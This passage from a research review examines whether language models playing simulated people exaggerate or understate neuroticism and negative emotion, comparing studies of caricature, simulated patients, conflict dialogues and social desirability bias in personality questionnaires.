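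Suppose a real anxious customer sends ten messages about a late parcel, and two express mild worry. A simulated customer might get the frequency wrong by expressing mild worry in eight of the ten, or get the intensity wrong by expressing panic in two.

Another error appears only when situations are compared. Suppose the real customer worries in two of ten messages about the parcel, in none of ten about opening hours and in seven of ten about a medical test. A simulated customer who worries in three of ten messages every time has the right average, but its anxiety doesn't vary with the topic.

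Counting emotion words per sentence measures how often emotion appears but mostly misses its intensity, because "worried" and "terrified" each count once. A rating from 1 to 5 mixes frequency and intensity. Neither method can show that a model fails to vary a character's emotion across situations unless the researcher puts the same character in several.

Testing the hypothesis also requires a calm character for comparison. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (2024) reports that models playing therapists used emotion words 1.27 to 2.16 times as often as human therapists did. Nobody had asked these models to sound distressed. If an anxious character uses twice as many emotion words as an anxious person, the cause may be a general tendency to name feelings. That would mean a higher *a*, not a steeper *b*, in the equation from the first section.

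### Measuring caricature with CoMPosT

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed an early method for measuring caricature in free text. They define a caricature as a portrait that exaggerates the features that set its subject apart. Their experiments used GPT-4 and mostly demographic personas, but the same steps would work for, say, an anxious person posting about parcel deliveries in an online forum:

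1. The researcher generates three sets of 100 posts. The first has both the persona and the topic. The second has the topic but replaces the persona with "a person". The third has the anxious person but no topic, so it contains whatever the model writes about anxious people when it has nothing else to write about.
2. The next step tests individuation, which means that the persona is distinguishable from the default. The researcher converts the posts to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and trains a classifier to tell the first set from the second. If it does no better than chance on posts it has not seen, the persona made no difference and there is no caricature.
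3. The last step measures exaggeration. The researcher finds the words that distinguish the third set from the second, perhaps "overthinking" and "dread" on one side and "courier" and "tracking" on the other. Subtracting the average embedding of the topic words from that of the persona words gives an axis, V, that runs from the topic to the persona.

The exaggeration score depends on how closely each set of posts S points along this axis, as measured by average cosine similarity:

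exaggeration = [cos(S(persona, topic), V) − cos(S(default, topic), V)] / [cos(S(persona, no topic), V) − cos(S(default, topic), V)]

Suppose the similarity is −0.20 for the default person's posts about deliveries, 0.30 for the anxious person's posts without a topic and 0.10 for the anxious person's posts about deliveries. The score is (0.10 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6. A score of 0 would mean that the anxious person's posts about deliveries leaned no further towards the persona than the default person's did, and a score of 1 would mean that they leaned as far as the anxious person's posts without a topic.

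In GPT-4's forum posts, the personas with the highest caricature scores were nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. If this also holds for personality traits, asking an anxious character how life is going should produce more caricature than asking about a particular refund.

The main limitation is that both ends of the scale come from the model. A score of 0.6 places the posts between GPT-4's default person and GPT-4's idea of an anxious person, but real anxious people might score 0.2 or 0.7. Researchers could check this by scoring real posts on the same axis. The score also depends on the choice of default. Cheng and colleagues found low scores for the "woman" persona, even though its posts without a topic included an enthusiastic review of a vacuum cleaner. Similarly, if a model's default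 person were already overwrought, its anxious person could score low.

### Political characters compared with their originals

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) used a human baseline, which CoMPosT lacks. They selected 1,186 real users of X who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election, and had six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families reply to the same posts as those users. One version of the prompt contained only a score for the user's political leaning, and the other contained the user's biography and 30 of their earlier posts.

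The clearest exaggeration was political. When simulating Republican users, DeepSeek expressed a Republican leaning in about 45% of replies when given only the score and 95% when given the earlier posts. But for users with no clear leaning, the earlier posts reduced the share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%. The models also overused partisan symbols. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's posts as in real ones. Some of this exaggeration may come from the instruction to keep replies under 100 characters, which favours slogans.

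Nudo and colleagues also measured toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, with an automatic classifier. About 5% of the users' own replies were toxic. The models wrote few toxic replies when they had only the political score, but with the earlier posts in the prompt, the Gemini models exceeded the human rate. To see whether a character was ruder than its original, the researchers ranked each simulated reply against the 30 posts in the prompt:

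P = (number of the user's posts with toxicity no higher than the reply's) / 30

If the replies were like the user's own posts, P would average about 0.5, and about one reply in ten would score above 0.9. Nearly all the models' replies clustered above 0.5, and the Gemini models' scores peaked sharply at the very top of the range.

None of this is evidence about neuroticism. The political results concern opinions and symbols, and a partisan slogan can express positive emotion. Toxicity is slightly more relevant, because volatile people anger easily, but rudeness is at least as much a sign of low agreeableness. The models were also rarely toxic when prompted with only a label, and most studies of neuroticism use labels.

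The percentile measure can still be used for negative emotion. Researchers could rate the anxiety in a person's own messages and see where the simulated ones rank among them. They should also rank the person's real reply, because almost anyone would answer an alarming message with more anxiety than usual. They should avoid simple counts of anxious words. If 20 of a person's 30 messages contain no such words, a simulated message with none ties with all 20 and gets a P of 0.67, which looks like exaggeration.

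### Anger in human and simulated disputes

Anger is part of neuroticism, and *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compares it directly in people and models. The researchers used the same 248 human disputes over a basketball jersey as in their later work on agreeableness, and assigned personalities in much the same way. They generated 250 more disputes with each of four models. A classifier scored the anger in each message from 0 to 1, and the researchers calculated the area under each dispute's anger curve, which is roughly its average anger.

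| | Average anger | Disputes that ended in a walk-away |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0% |

Characters played by all four models showed 1.6 to 2.3 times as much anger as people did. Claude's characters were the angriest but never walked away, so their anger apparently showed more in their wording than in their behaviour. A character can complain bitterly in every message and still settle, which helps explain how simulated people can seem both too accommodating and too emotional.

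Kwon and colleagues also compared how anger rose and fell during disputes, using dynamic time warping, a method that stretches one curve to fit another before measuring the distance between them. The average distance was 0.86 between two human disputes, 1.05 between a GPT-4.1 dispute and a human one, and between 1.2 and 1.3 for the other models. Disputes from the same model were more alike than human disputes were.

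Some of the extra anger in simulated disputes may be an artefact of the classifier. In one dispute that Claude simulated, the buyer thanked the seller for offering to remove a review and asked again for an apology. That message scored 0.87 for anger, while the seller's refusal to apologise scored only 0.15. If models write more messages like the buyer's than people do, the classifier will exaggerate the difference in anger between them, even though it scores both.

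Even if the difference is real, it is a difference in averages. Kwon and colleagues did not report anger separately for characters with high and low neuroticism, so the excess could be the same in both groups.

### Neuroticism that is hard to miss

Several studies do assign neuroticism, and in the more recent ones the trait is highly visible. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) had simulated users book hotels and restaurants through a simulated assistant. GPT-4o, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.0 Flash generated 9,000 dialogues, 900 for each end of the five traits. Two LLM judges picked each user's three most evident traits from a list of ten and rated them from 1 to 5. The intended trait scored 0 if it was not among the three.

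Neuroticism averaged 4.94 out of a possible 5 per dialogue, the highest of the ten, so the judges must have picked it at least 98.8% of the time. Neurotic users brought 77% of dialogues to a natural end, compared with 90% overall, and had the lowest rate of successful bookings.

Real anxious people sometimes hesitate over a reservation, but it is hard to believe that 98.8% of them are recognisable from the way they book a table. However, Shoaeinaeini and colleagues gave each simulated user a single trait and told it to express that trait through its behaviour, so an anxious user who booked calmly would not have followed the prompt. Extraversion (4.92), openness (4.85) and agreeableness (4.84) were almost as visible, so the result is not specific to negative emotion.

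In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the situation changes how a trait is expressed. GPT-5.2 played a chat partner, or a salesperson or customer in an electronics shop. The prompt specified one high trait or none, and an emotional style, a rational style or neither. The researchers generated 20 dialogues for each of the 54 combinations in both English and Japanese, or 1,080 in each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the character's traits from 1 to 5.

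The researchers used ω² to estimate how much of the variation in scores each factor explained. When they varied trait and role, the trait instruction explained 93% of the variation in neuroticism but only 5% in agreeableness. The figures were 73% and 10% when they varied trait and style, and 68% and 12% when they varied all three factors. In casual English chat, every neurotic character received the maximum score of 5 in every style, even when the prompt asked for a rational style.

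These results fit a failure to vary with the situation, though the large percentages partly reflect the design. Nagao and colleagues compared an instruction to show high neuroticism with no instruction, so the gap is wider if the model is calm by default. Scores that are all 5 also leave less variation for other factors to explain. And a scale that stops at 5 can't distinguish a very anxious character from an absurdly anxious one. Role did have some effect, and a rational salesperson seemed less neurotic in Japanese than in English.

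Han and colleagues counted negative emotion words in the four settings of their experiment. Their figures list the higher rates under low neuroticism, but the labels are probably reversed, because neurotic people generally use more negative emotion words and say "I" more. If so, negative emotion words made up 4.3% of what neurotic characters wrote in an ice-breaking chat about things like hobbies and 4.1% in a dispute over a refund, compared with 2.5% for calm characters in every setting.

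The share of negative words stayed constant, although one would expect people to use more of them in the dispute than in the chat. Agreeable characters' share of positive words was just as constant, at about 10.3% in both situations. Either the characters' vocabulary hardly responds to the situation, whatever the trait, or the counts are flawed. An LLM rating of overall tone did change as expected, from positive in the chat to negative in the dispute.

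In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) took 826 questionnaires that GPT-4o had completed and changed the answers so that each had the highest possible neuroticism score, 6. Five models wrote a description of a person to match each questionnaire, then answered the questionnaire again as that person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's characters scored 6.00, GPT-4o's 5.96 and Llama 3.1 70B's 5.91, but GPT-3.5's scored only 4.05 and Llama 3.2 3B's 3.94.

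The experiment could reveal a shortfall in neuroticism but not an excess, because no character could score above 6. Maximising neuroticism raised the share of women among Claude's characters from 88% to 98%, and the share of GPT-4o's characters with progressive politics from 35% to 48%. Amidei and colleagues note that research on people gives some support for both links. The changes were much smaller than those from maximising psychoticism, a trait that includes aggression and antisocial behaviour.

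### Simulated patients

Simulated patients allow a better test, because psychiatry has standard scales for distress and large samples of human answers. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with real respondents on eight questionnaires. The main one was the PHQ-9, on which people rate how often they have had each of nine depression symptoms, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The prompts specified how severe the depression was.

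| Severity in the prompt | Standard range of totals | Models' median total |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 25 |

At every level except the highest, where there is little room for excess, the typical simulated patient was more depressed than the prompt specified. When the prompt mentioned only a mild effect on daily life instead of "mild depression", the two models tested still exceeded the mild range in 94% to 98% of responses. This suggests that the excess doesn't occur only because "mild depression" sounds like a diagnosis, for which the usual threshold is 10.

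The study's explanation is that the model answers each question at the level typical of the stated severity. If "moderate" means 2, nine answers of 2 make 18, well above the moderate range. A real person might reach 12 with three symptoms nearly every day, three on several days and three not at all. The simulated patients did answer more evenly than real people. Among responses with totals from 15 to 24, real people answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions and the models to at most 4.5%.

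Over-regularisation leads directly to exaggerated negative emotion. The model gives the simulated patient nearly every symptom of depression, so the total score is too high even though few of the answers are extreme. The simulated patients' symptoms were less intense than those of real people with the same total score.

People who fake an illness don't answer as evenly as the models do, so imitating a patient doesn't by itself explain the evenness. In another experiment, students who pretended to have been injured in order to claim money filled in a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. For models playing injured students, the figure was at most 0.37.

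Patients answer about every symptom on a questionnaire but can leave most of them out in conversation. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 21 interviews in which clinicians questioned actors playing patients with respiratory illnesses, and had ten models answer the same questions. The models gave fewer emotionally neutral replies than the actors and more that a classifier labelled as fear, disgust or sadness. The share of neutral replies differed from the actors' by about 11 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 for GPT-5.2.

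Reply length partly explains the difference for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36 words per reply, compared with 13 for the actors, and a longer reply has more room for feelings. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also averaged 13 words, and its share of neutral replies still differed from the actors' by about 12 points. Disgust accounted for most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's difference from the actors, while sadness was nearly the same. Disgust is a strange emotion for a patient to overdo, and the classifier may have reacted to descriptions of phlegm. The actors are also an imperfect baseline, because they were imitating patients too.

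Simulated patients with depression also recover too predictably. According to *PSI-Bench* (2026), they spread the verbal signs of depression more widely through a conversation than human patients, which supports the idea that simulated characters express distress in nearly every line. But they also move from negative to positive emotion along much the same path each time, and they pass through the stages of therapy faster than human patients do. A character whose mood reliably lifts by the end of the session has too little negative emotion at that point.

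*Feel the Difference?* (2025) compared how emotion changed over the course of real and generated therapy sessions, and found almost no correlation between real and simulated clients (0.014 for how positive or negative they sounded). The paper treats this as a failure to reproduce real emotion. However, real clients correlated at only 0.015 with one another, so a perfect simulation would have got about the same result. The correlation of 0.22 among simulated clients is more informative, because it shows that they were more alike than real ones.

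Clinicians are often satisfied with individual simulated patients. Two psychologists gave the 12 depressed characters in *TalkDep* (2025) an average of 3.92 out of 5 for qualities including emotional consistency and realistic symptoms. Psychiatrists who assessed the simulated patient in *PSYCHE* (2025) said that its brief replies closely resembled those of real patients with depression, and the simulated patient tended not to volunteer thoughts of suicide. *PatientAct* (2026) scored only 0.32 points out of 5 higher than earlier simulators on whether emotions seemed genuine and proportionate, and concludes that the bigger problems are how patients disclose information and push back.

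The models also give patients different emotions depending on their diagnosis. In *MyMentorLLM* (2026), simulated patients with depression mostly expressed sadness, those with generalised anxiety mostly expressed fear and anticipation, and those with borderline personality disorder expressed a broad range of negative emotions. These differences meet CoMPosT's criterion of individuation, but they don't show whether the models exaggerate each patient's emotions.

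These favourable ratings are compatible with the questionnaire results, because a patient with every symptom at a middling level is believable alone and looks wrong only beside 50 others with the same answers. In one test, *The Average Patient* used TalkDep's characters and found that they, too, varied less than real respondents.

### Why easy detection does not prove excess

The studies in which neuroticism is most visible have no human baseline, and a trait can be easy to detect simply because scores vary little within each group. Suppose anxious and calm people differ by 0.8 points on average on a rating scale, with a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group. If the groups are equal in size and scores are normally distributed, a rater using the best cut-off will classify 69% of people correctly. If a model's characters also differ by 0.8 points but have a standard deviation of only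 0.2, the rater will classify 98% correctly, even though the anxious characters are no more distressed on average than anxious people.

Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) found neuroticism the hardest trait to simulate. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Haiku answer questions about their preferences and views while simulating different levels of each trait. An LLM classifier detected no sign of either high or low neuroticism in nearly half of the texts written for that trait. Most of the models came across as calm even when prompted to show high neuroticism.

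Differences in design could explain much of this conflict.

| | Task | Neuroticism in the prompt | How the rater scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molchanova and colleagues | Questions about preferences and views | Five levels, from low to high | Low, balanced, high or not detectable |
| Shoaeinaeini and colleagues | Booking a hotel or restaurant | One of the two extremes | Among the three most evident of ten traits, then 1 to 5 |
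| Nagao and colleagues | Casual chat, or buying or selling electronics | High or not mentioned | 1 to 5 |

A question about someone's preferences gives them little to worry about, whereas a booking involves choices that could go wrong. The prompts also asked for a range of levels, and calm has few visible signs, so some of the texts without any sign of neuroticism probably came from prompts that asked for a calm person. In a study by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, emotionally stable users likewise scored lower for visibility (3.1) than neurotic ones (4.9). The low visibility of calm can't explain why characters who were supposed to be highly neurotic seemed calm.

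The rater may account for some of those cases. Human annotators agreed less about neuroticism than about any other trait, and the classifier's scores differed from theirs by an average of 1.77 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Molchanova and colleagues may therefore have missed some anxiety. Their raters could also answer that the trait was undetectable, while a judge who must choose a number from 1 to 5 must assign some level of it to every text.

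The choice of model probably matters most. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral had a strong bias towards low neuroticism, but GPT-4o expressed different levels successfully and was only slightly biased the same way. Amidei and colleagues found a similar divide on a different task, where GPT-4o scored close to the maximum and GPT-3.5 fell about two points short. Older and smaller models seem to have had trouble portraying an anxious person at all, so their failures are weak evidence that newer models understate anxiety when the prompt asks for it.

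## The case that models default to calm and likable people

Newer models can play an anxious person when prompted to, but many prompts don't specify a temperament. They give only an age, a job and a home town, or no details at all. On one view, models then produce people who are too agreeable and too calm. This view fits the claim that simulated people are too nice, but contradicts the claim that they are too distressed.

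A single cause, social desirability bias, would explain both errors. People generally prefer to score low on neuroticism and high on the other four Big Five traits, so this bias should both raise agreeableness and lower neuroticism.

### How GPT-4's answers change with the number of questions

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated this bias in language models in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They used a questionnaire of 100 statements, each rated from 1 to 5, and varied how many they put in each prompt. Every batch started a new conversation, so the model could not see its answers to earlier batches. The table shows GPT-4's averages over 30 runs.

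| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change of 1.2 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview about the work, co-author Johannes Eichstaedt calls the effect size "insane" and says effects this large never occur in people.

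The number of questions may matter because twenty statements about making friends are easier to recognize as a personality test than one. When Salecha and colleagues gave models five random questions and asked for their source, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its answers even when the prompt contained only one question, by about as much as asking five questions at once.

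This check matters because, by the twentieth question in a batch, the model has already given nineteen answers and may be staying consistent with them. The announcement shifted the answers even when the model had no earlier answers to match. Consistency could still explain some of the later growth, from 1.06 standard deviations at ten questions to 1.20 at twenty.

All eight models in the study shifted in the desirable direction, but by very different amounts. When the number of questions rose from one to ten, the change was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5, 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.18 for Llama 2. Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models are more biased. That holds within each developer's range but not across developers, since Claude 3 Haiku is newer than GPT-3.5 and shifted less. Recognising the test can't be the whole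 explanation, because Claude 3 identified the survey about as reliably as GPT-4 did, yet its answers changed much less.

With one question per prompt, most of GPT-4's scores were close to 3, which noncommittal answering could explain. But a shift away from noncommittal answers would not by itself explain why the scores moved in the flattering direction for all five traits.

The researchers also had to rule out agree bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. They wrote one version of the questionnaire with only positively coded statements and another with every statement reversed by a negation. If GPT-4 were only agreeing, its agreeableness score should rise on the first version and fall on the second. The bias toward likable answers remained in both, at 1.15 standard deviations with positive coding and 0.54 with reverse coding, compared with 1.22 on the standard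 questionnaire.

Reversing the statements removed about half of the bias. The other remedies, which were paraphrasing the statements, shuffling them and changing the randomness of the model's output, made little difference. It is less clear why reversal helped. If it worked by counteracting agree bias, the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of statement, should fall between the other two versions, but it doesn't. Perhaps negated statements are harder to answer consistently, in which case the lower figure is partly noise and not a better estimate.

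### Default profiles up to GPT-5

Salecha and colleagues compared GPT-4 with itself, which shows that its answers are unstable but not which of them are wrong. Finding the wrong ones requires human scores, which *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (June 2026) provides. In that study, three OpenAI models each answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire 20 times without a persona.

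| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) |

GPT-5 scores 0.85 human standard deviations above the average person on agreeableness and 1.06 below on neuroticism. The error in neuroticism is larger, and it is in the opposite direction from what affective exaggeration would suggest. Both scores are nearly the same in all three models, so the bias does not appear to grow with each generation. However, this study measures the level of the scores, while Salecha and colleagues measured how far they move.

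Extraversion does not fit this explanation so well. It is a desirable trait, and GPT-3.5 overstates it, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 score almost exactly at the human average. GPT-5's conscientiousness, however, is more than one and a half standard deviations too high. Someone diligent, kind, curious and calm, but not especially outgoing, sounds more like a good assistant than a person who wants to be liked.

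The same study offers weak evidence that the models act less agreeably than their questionnaire scores suggest. The models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. All three models cooperated more when their prompts included their own questionnaire scores. If the scores had accurately described how the models already played, including them should have changed little. But the comparison cannot rule out that any mention of personality encourages cooperation.

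GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the models of late 2026 may answer differently. Huang and Weatherhead and colleagues tested newer models, but only while the models were playing someone, so those studies contain no default profiles.

### Personas without a stated temperament

A model's default calm could disappear when it is given a person to play. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) tested this in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, using "silicon personas", descriptions built from the survey data of real people. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the age, sex, ethnic background, education, occupation, income and family circumstances of each of 1,000 respondents to a British personality survey. The models then answered a Big Five questionnaire as each person.

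The answers leaned towards the desirable end of all five traits, even though each statement went into a separate prompt. Salecha and colleagues had found GPT-4 close to the middle of the scale under that condition. Demographic details did not make the characters more ordinary. When short, random self-descriptions replaced the demographics, GPT-4's answers were distributed much more like those of real people.

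Petrov and colleagues then compared each simulated person with the original. They took the absolute difference on each trait and averaged it over the five traits, which gave an error of about 0.6 points for both models. The error was larger for people who were less agreeable, less conscientious, less extraverted, less open and more neurotic. (A figure caption ends by listing "emotionally stable" people among those the models represent badly. This must be a slip, because the same caption reports that the error rises with neuroticism, and the main text agrees.)

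An absolute error has no sign, so it can provide only indirect evidence that the simulated people were too calm. If a model gives every persona the average human neuroticism score, it will be equally wrong about very calm and very anxious people, and its error won't correlate with their neuroticism. If it gives every persona a score well below average, it will be roughly right about calm people and badly wrong about anxious ones, which is the pattern Petrov and colleagues found. This argument is loose because the error covers five traits and neurotic people also tend to be less agreeable.

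The result is less damning than it first appears, because age, sex and occupation reveal little about temperament. No simulator could have identified from these prompts which of the 1,000 people were anxious, though a good one could still have matched the group's average.

### When the model writes the biography

Researchers who want richer personas often have a language model write them. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used six open-weight models to generate about a million personas of four kinds. The simplest contained only census facts. In the second kind, the model added objective details such as income, and in the third it added subjective ones such as political views. The fourth kind was a free-form biography.

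The personas became more positive as the model wrote more, according to an automatic measure of sentiment. Words like "love", "proud" and "community" were prominent in the biographies, and words for hardship were mostly missing. The choice of persona also affected results. In a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, the electorate made up of personas with biographies voted Democratic in every state.

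Sentiment doesn't measure personality. Many worriers love their families and are proud of their work, and the election result may have nothing to do with temperament. A smaller study gives a better idea of how a cheerful biography can lead to a low neuroticism score. In *Agentic Society*, Bai, Sun and Yin (2024) had the Chinese model GLM-4 write biographies for about 60 people drawn from US census data, then fill in a 120-item questionnaire for each. The model described one of them, a divorced 39-year-old state employee with a doctorate, as "resilient and self-sufficient". In a published sample of its reasoning, it rejected the statement "Dislike myself" because of "the positive self-image implicit in the background", which GLM-4 had written itself.

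Across age groups, GLM-4's characters averaged between 90 and 94 on agreeableness and between 6 and 19 on neuroticism, while the human averages were all fairly close to 50. These gaps are probably smaller than they look, because the two sets of figures seem to be on different scales. The human scores probably have a standard deviation of 10, and the simulated ones are probably percentiles. If so, the characters were about 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations too agreeable and 0.9 to 1.5 too calm. Those errors are still large, and the one for agreeableness is somewhat larger than in GPT-5's default profile.

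### GPT-4o's anxious students

The evidence so far is fairly consistent, but one replication of a human study points the other way. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025) simulated a sample of Spanish university students who had taken the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire. Given ages and genders that matched the real sample, GPT-4o wrote descriptions of 826 students and then answered the questionnaire as each one. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no questions, six for each of four scales, so each scale is scored from 0 to 6. The scales are neuroticism, extraversion, psychoticism and a Lie scale, which measures social desirability with questions about small faults that nearly everyone has.

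The simulated students averaged 3.28 on neuroticism, compared with 2.52 for the real ones, an excess of 0.4 standard deviations. They were also far more introverted, with 2.21 on extraversion against 4.56. Yet they were extremely keen to look good. In five of the six languages that Ferreira and colleagues tested, the simulated students averaged between 5.8 and 6.0 out of 6 on the Lie scale. (The Spanish version scores this scale in reverse, and there too the simulated students gave more flattering answers than the real ones.)

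This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one bias explains everything. The students GPT-4o played scored close to the maximum for social desirability but were not calm. A student who denies every petty fault but admits to constant worry is not giving the most flattering answers available.

Part of the excess comes from stereotypes. The 80 simulated students of art and design averaged 5.86 out of 6 on neuroticism, with a standard deviation of only 0.41, while students of science and engineering averaged 2.03. Real arts students tend to be more neurotic than others, but surely it isn't true that nearly all of them would score close to the maximum. This is over-regularisation by field of study rather than by trait. It explains only a little over a third of the excess, since the average without the arts students would still be about 3.0.

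GPT-4o wasn't especially calm on this questionnaire even without a persona. It averaged 2.74 in Spanish at the usual randomness setting, slightly above the real students, and individual runs varied widely. With randomness set to zero, it averaged 4.68. But on the Big Five questionnaire, it was more than a standard deviation calmer than people.

Ferreira and colleagues warn that a model so strongly biased toward socially desirable answers might under-report psychological distress or substance use in health research. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, from November 2026, raises a similar concern about stigmatized health issues. The concern is reasonable, but the simulated students are an odd example of it because they reported too much distress. Carpi and De Vincenzo's study did not report a shift in neuroticism for its simulated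 Italian students, so it doesn't support the claim that models default to calm people either.

### What editing does to an author's apparent personality

In all these studies, the model decided both what a character was like and how to express it. Editing separates the two because a person has already supplied the content. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B polish texts written by people, including 2,348 essays whose writers had taken a Big Five questionnaire. The prompts were neutral, such as requests to rephrase a text or correct its grammar. Classifiers trained on the original essays then predicted the writers' traits from the edited versions.

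After editing, the essays made their writers seem more agreeable (d = 0.27) and less extraverted (d = 0.52). Apparent neuroticism changed negligibly. A d of 0.27 is small, about enough to move an average writer to the 61st percentile. The classifiers were not very accurate even on the original essays, scoring .66 compared with .51 for random guessing.

Polishing a text therefore makes its author seem more likable but not calmer. This may be because the calm comes from what models write about, and the content of these essays was already set. Alternatively, changes in different parts of neuroticism may have cancelled out. In the edited essays, anger words became less frequent and sadness words more frequent, while the frequency of anxiety words hardly changed. Swearing almost disappeared, which would help to make an author seem agreeable.

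Editing did not exaggerate the differences between authors either. The correlation between an author's neuroticism and their use of negative emotion words was .19 before editing and .20 after.

### Where the two views actually conflict

Nobody in this debate has much reason to deny that models overstate agreeableness by default. The dispute is about neuroticism, and differences in what the prompts contained explain much of it.

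Measuring the slope requires prompts that state at least two different levels of neuroticism. A study whose prompts don't mention neuroticism can only measure mean shift, and a study with only very neurotic characters can't separate mean shift from slope.

| Study | What the prompt stated about neuroticism or distress | What the study measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salecha and colleagues | Nothing, no persona | Change in the default level | Falls as the number of questions rises |
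| *Effects of personality steering* | Nothing, no persona | Mean shift | Too low |
| Petrov and colleagues | Nothing, demographic persona | Mean shift | Answers lean low |
| Bai and colleagues | Nothing, biography by the model | Mean shift | Too low |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Nothing, description by the model | Mean shift | Too high |
| Kwon and colleagues | Levels drawn from real people | Mean shift in anger | Too high |
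| Molchanova and colleagues | Five levels | Slope | Mostly too weak, in older models |
| Nagao and colleagues | High or not mentioned | Slope | Strong, no human baseline |
| *The Average Patient* | Four levels of depression | Level and slope | Too high at three of the four levels |

GPT-5's default neuroticism of 2.11 is therefore compatible with the conspicuously neurotic characters that Nagao and colleagues got from GPT-5.2, because a model can have both a low average and a steep slope, as in the invented example in the first section. Molchanova and colleagues disagree with Nagao and colleagues about the slope, mostly because Molchanova's team tested older models.

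*The Average Patient* is harder to place. Its simulated patients were too depressed overall, which is consistent with amplification, but their scores rose, if anything, too little with severity. From "mild" to "severe", the models' median totals rose by 13 points, while the midpoints of the standard ranges rise by 16.5. The scale's upper limit explains part of this gap. A steep jump between healthy and mildly depressed people would not have shown up, because no prompt described a healthy person.

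Two conflicts remain. In the first, Ferreira and colleagues found that their simulated students were too neurotic, while Petrov and Bai and their colleagues found that their characters were too calm. None of the three teams mentioned neuroticism in the prompt, so the distinction between mean shift and slope doesn't explain the difference. Biographies written by the model can't explain it, because Bai and colleagues used them too. Youth can't either, because the youngest of Bai and colleagues' characters were the calmest. The choice of model may matter, but GPT-4o without a persona was calm on one questionnaire and not on the other, which suggests that the questionnaire or the instructions around it had a large effect.

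The other conflict is that models seem unusually calm when they fill in questionnaires but unusually irritable in conversation. Kwon and colleagues matched the spread of their characters' personalities to that of real participants, so their comparison measures a shift in the mean. The characters were still much angrier than people when arguing about a basketball jersey. Unless the anger classifier is at fault, this contradicts the questionnaire results.

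## The case that the scores reflect the measuring instrument

If a model's characters are calm on questionnaires but irritable in conversation, the model may have an odd personality, or the two instruments may be inaccurate in different ways. Sceptics favour the second explanation, arguing that a trait score is evidence of bias only if the instrument measures the same thing in models as in people.

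Psychologists call this requirement measurement invariance. Two respondents with the same level of a trait must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write it as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where F is the distribution of the answers x, w is the trait level and v is the group. If the equation fails for people and models, a model's 4.3 for agreeableness and a person's 3.7 are not on the same scale, and the difference between them is not a bias.

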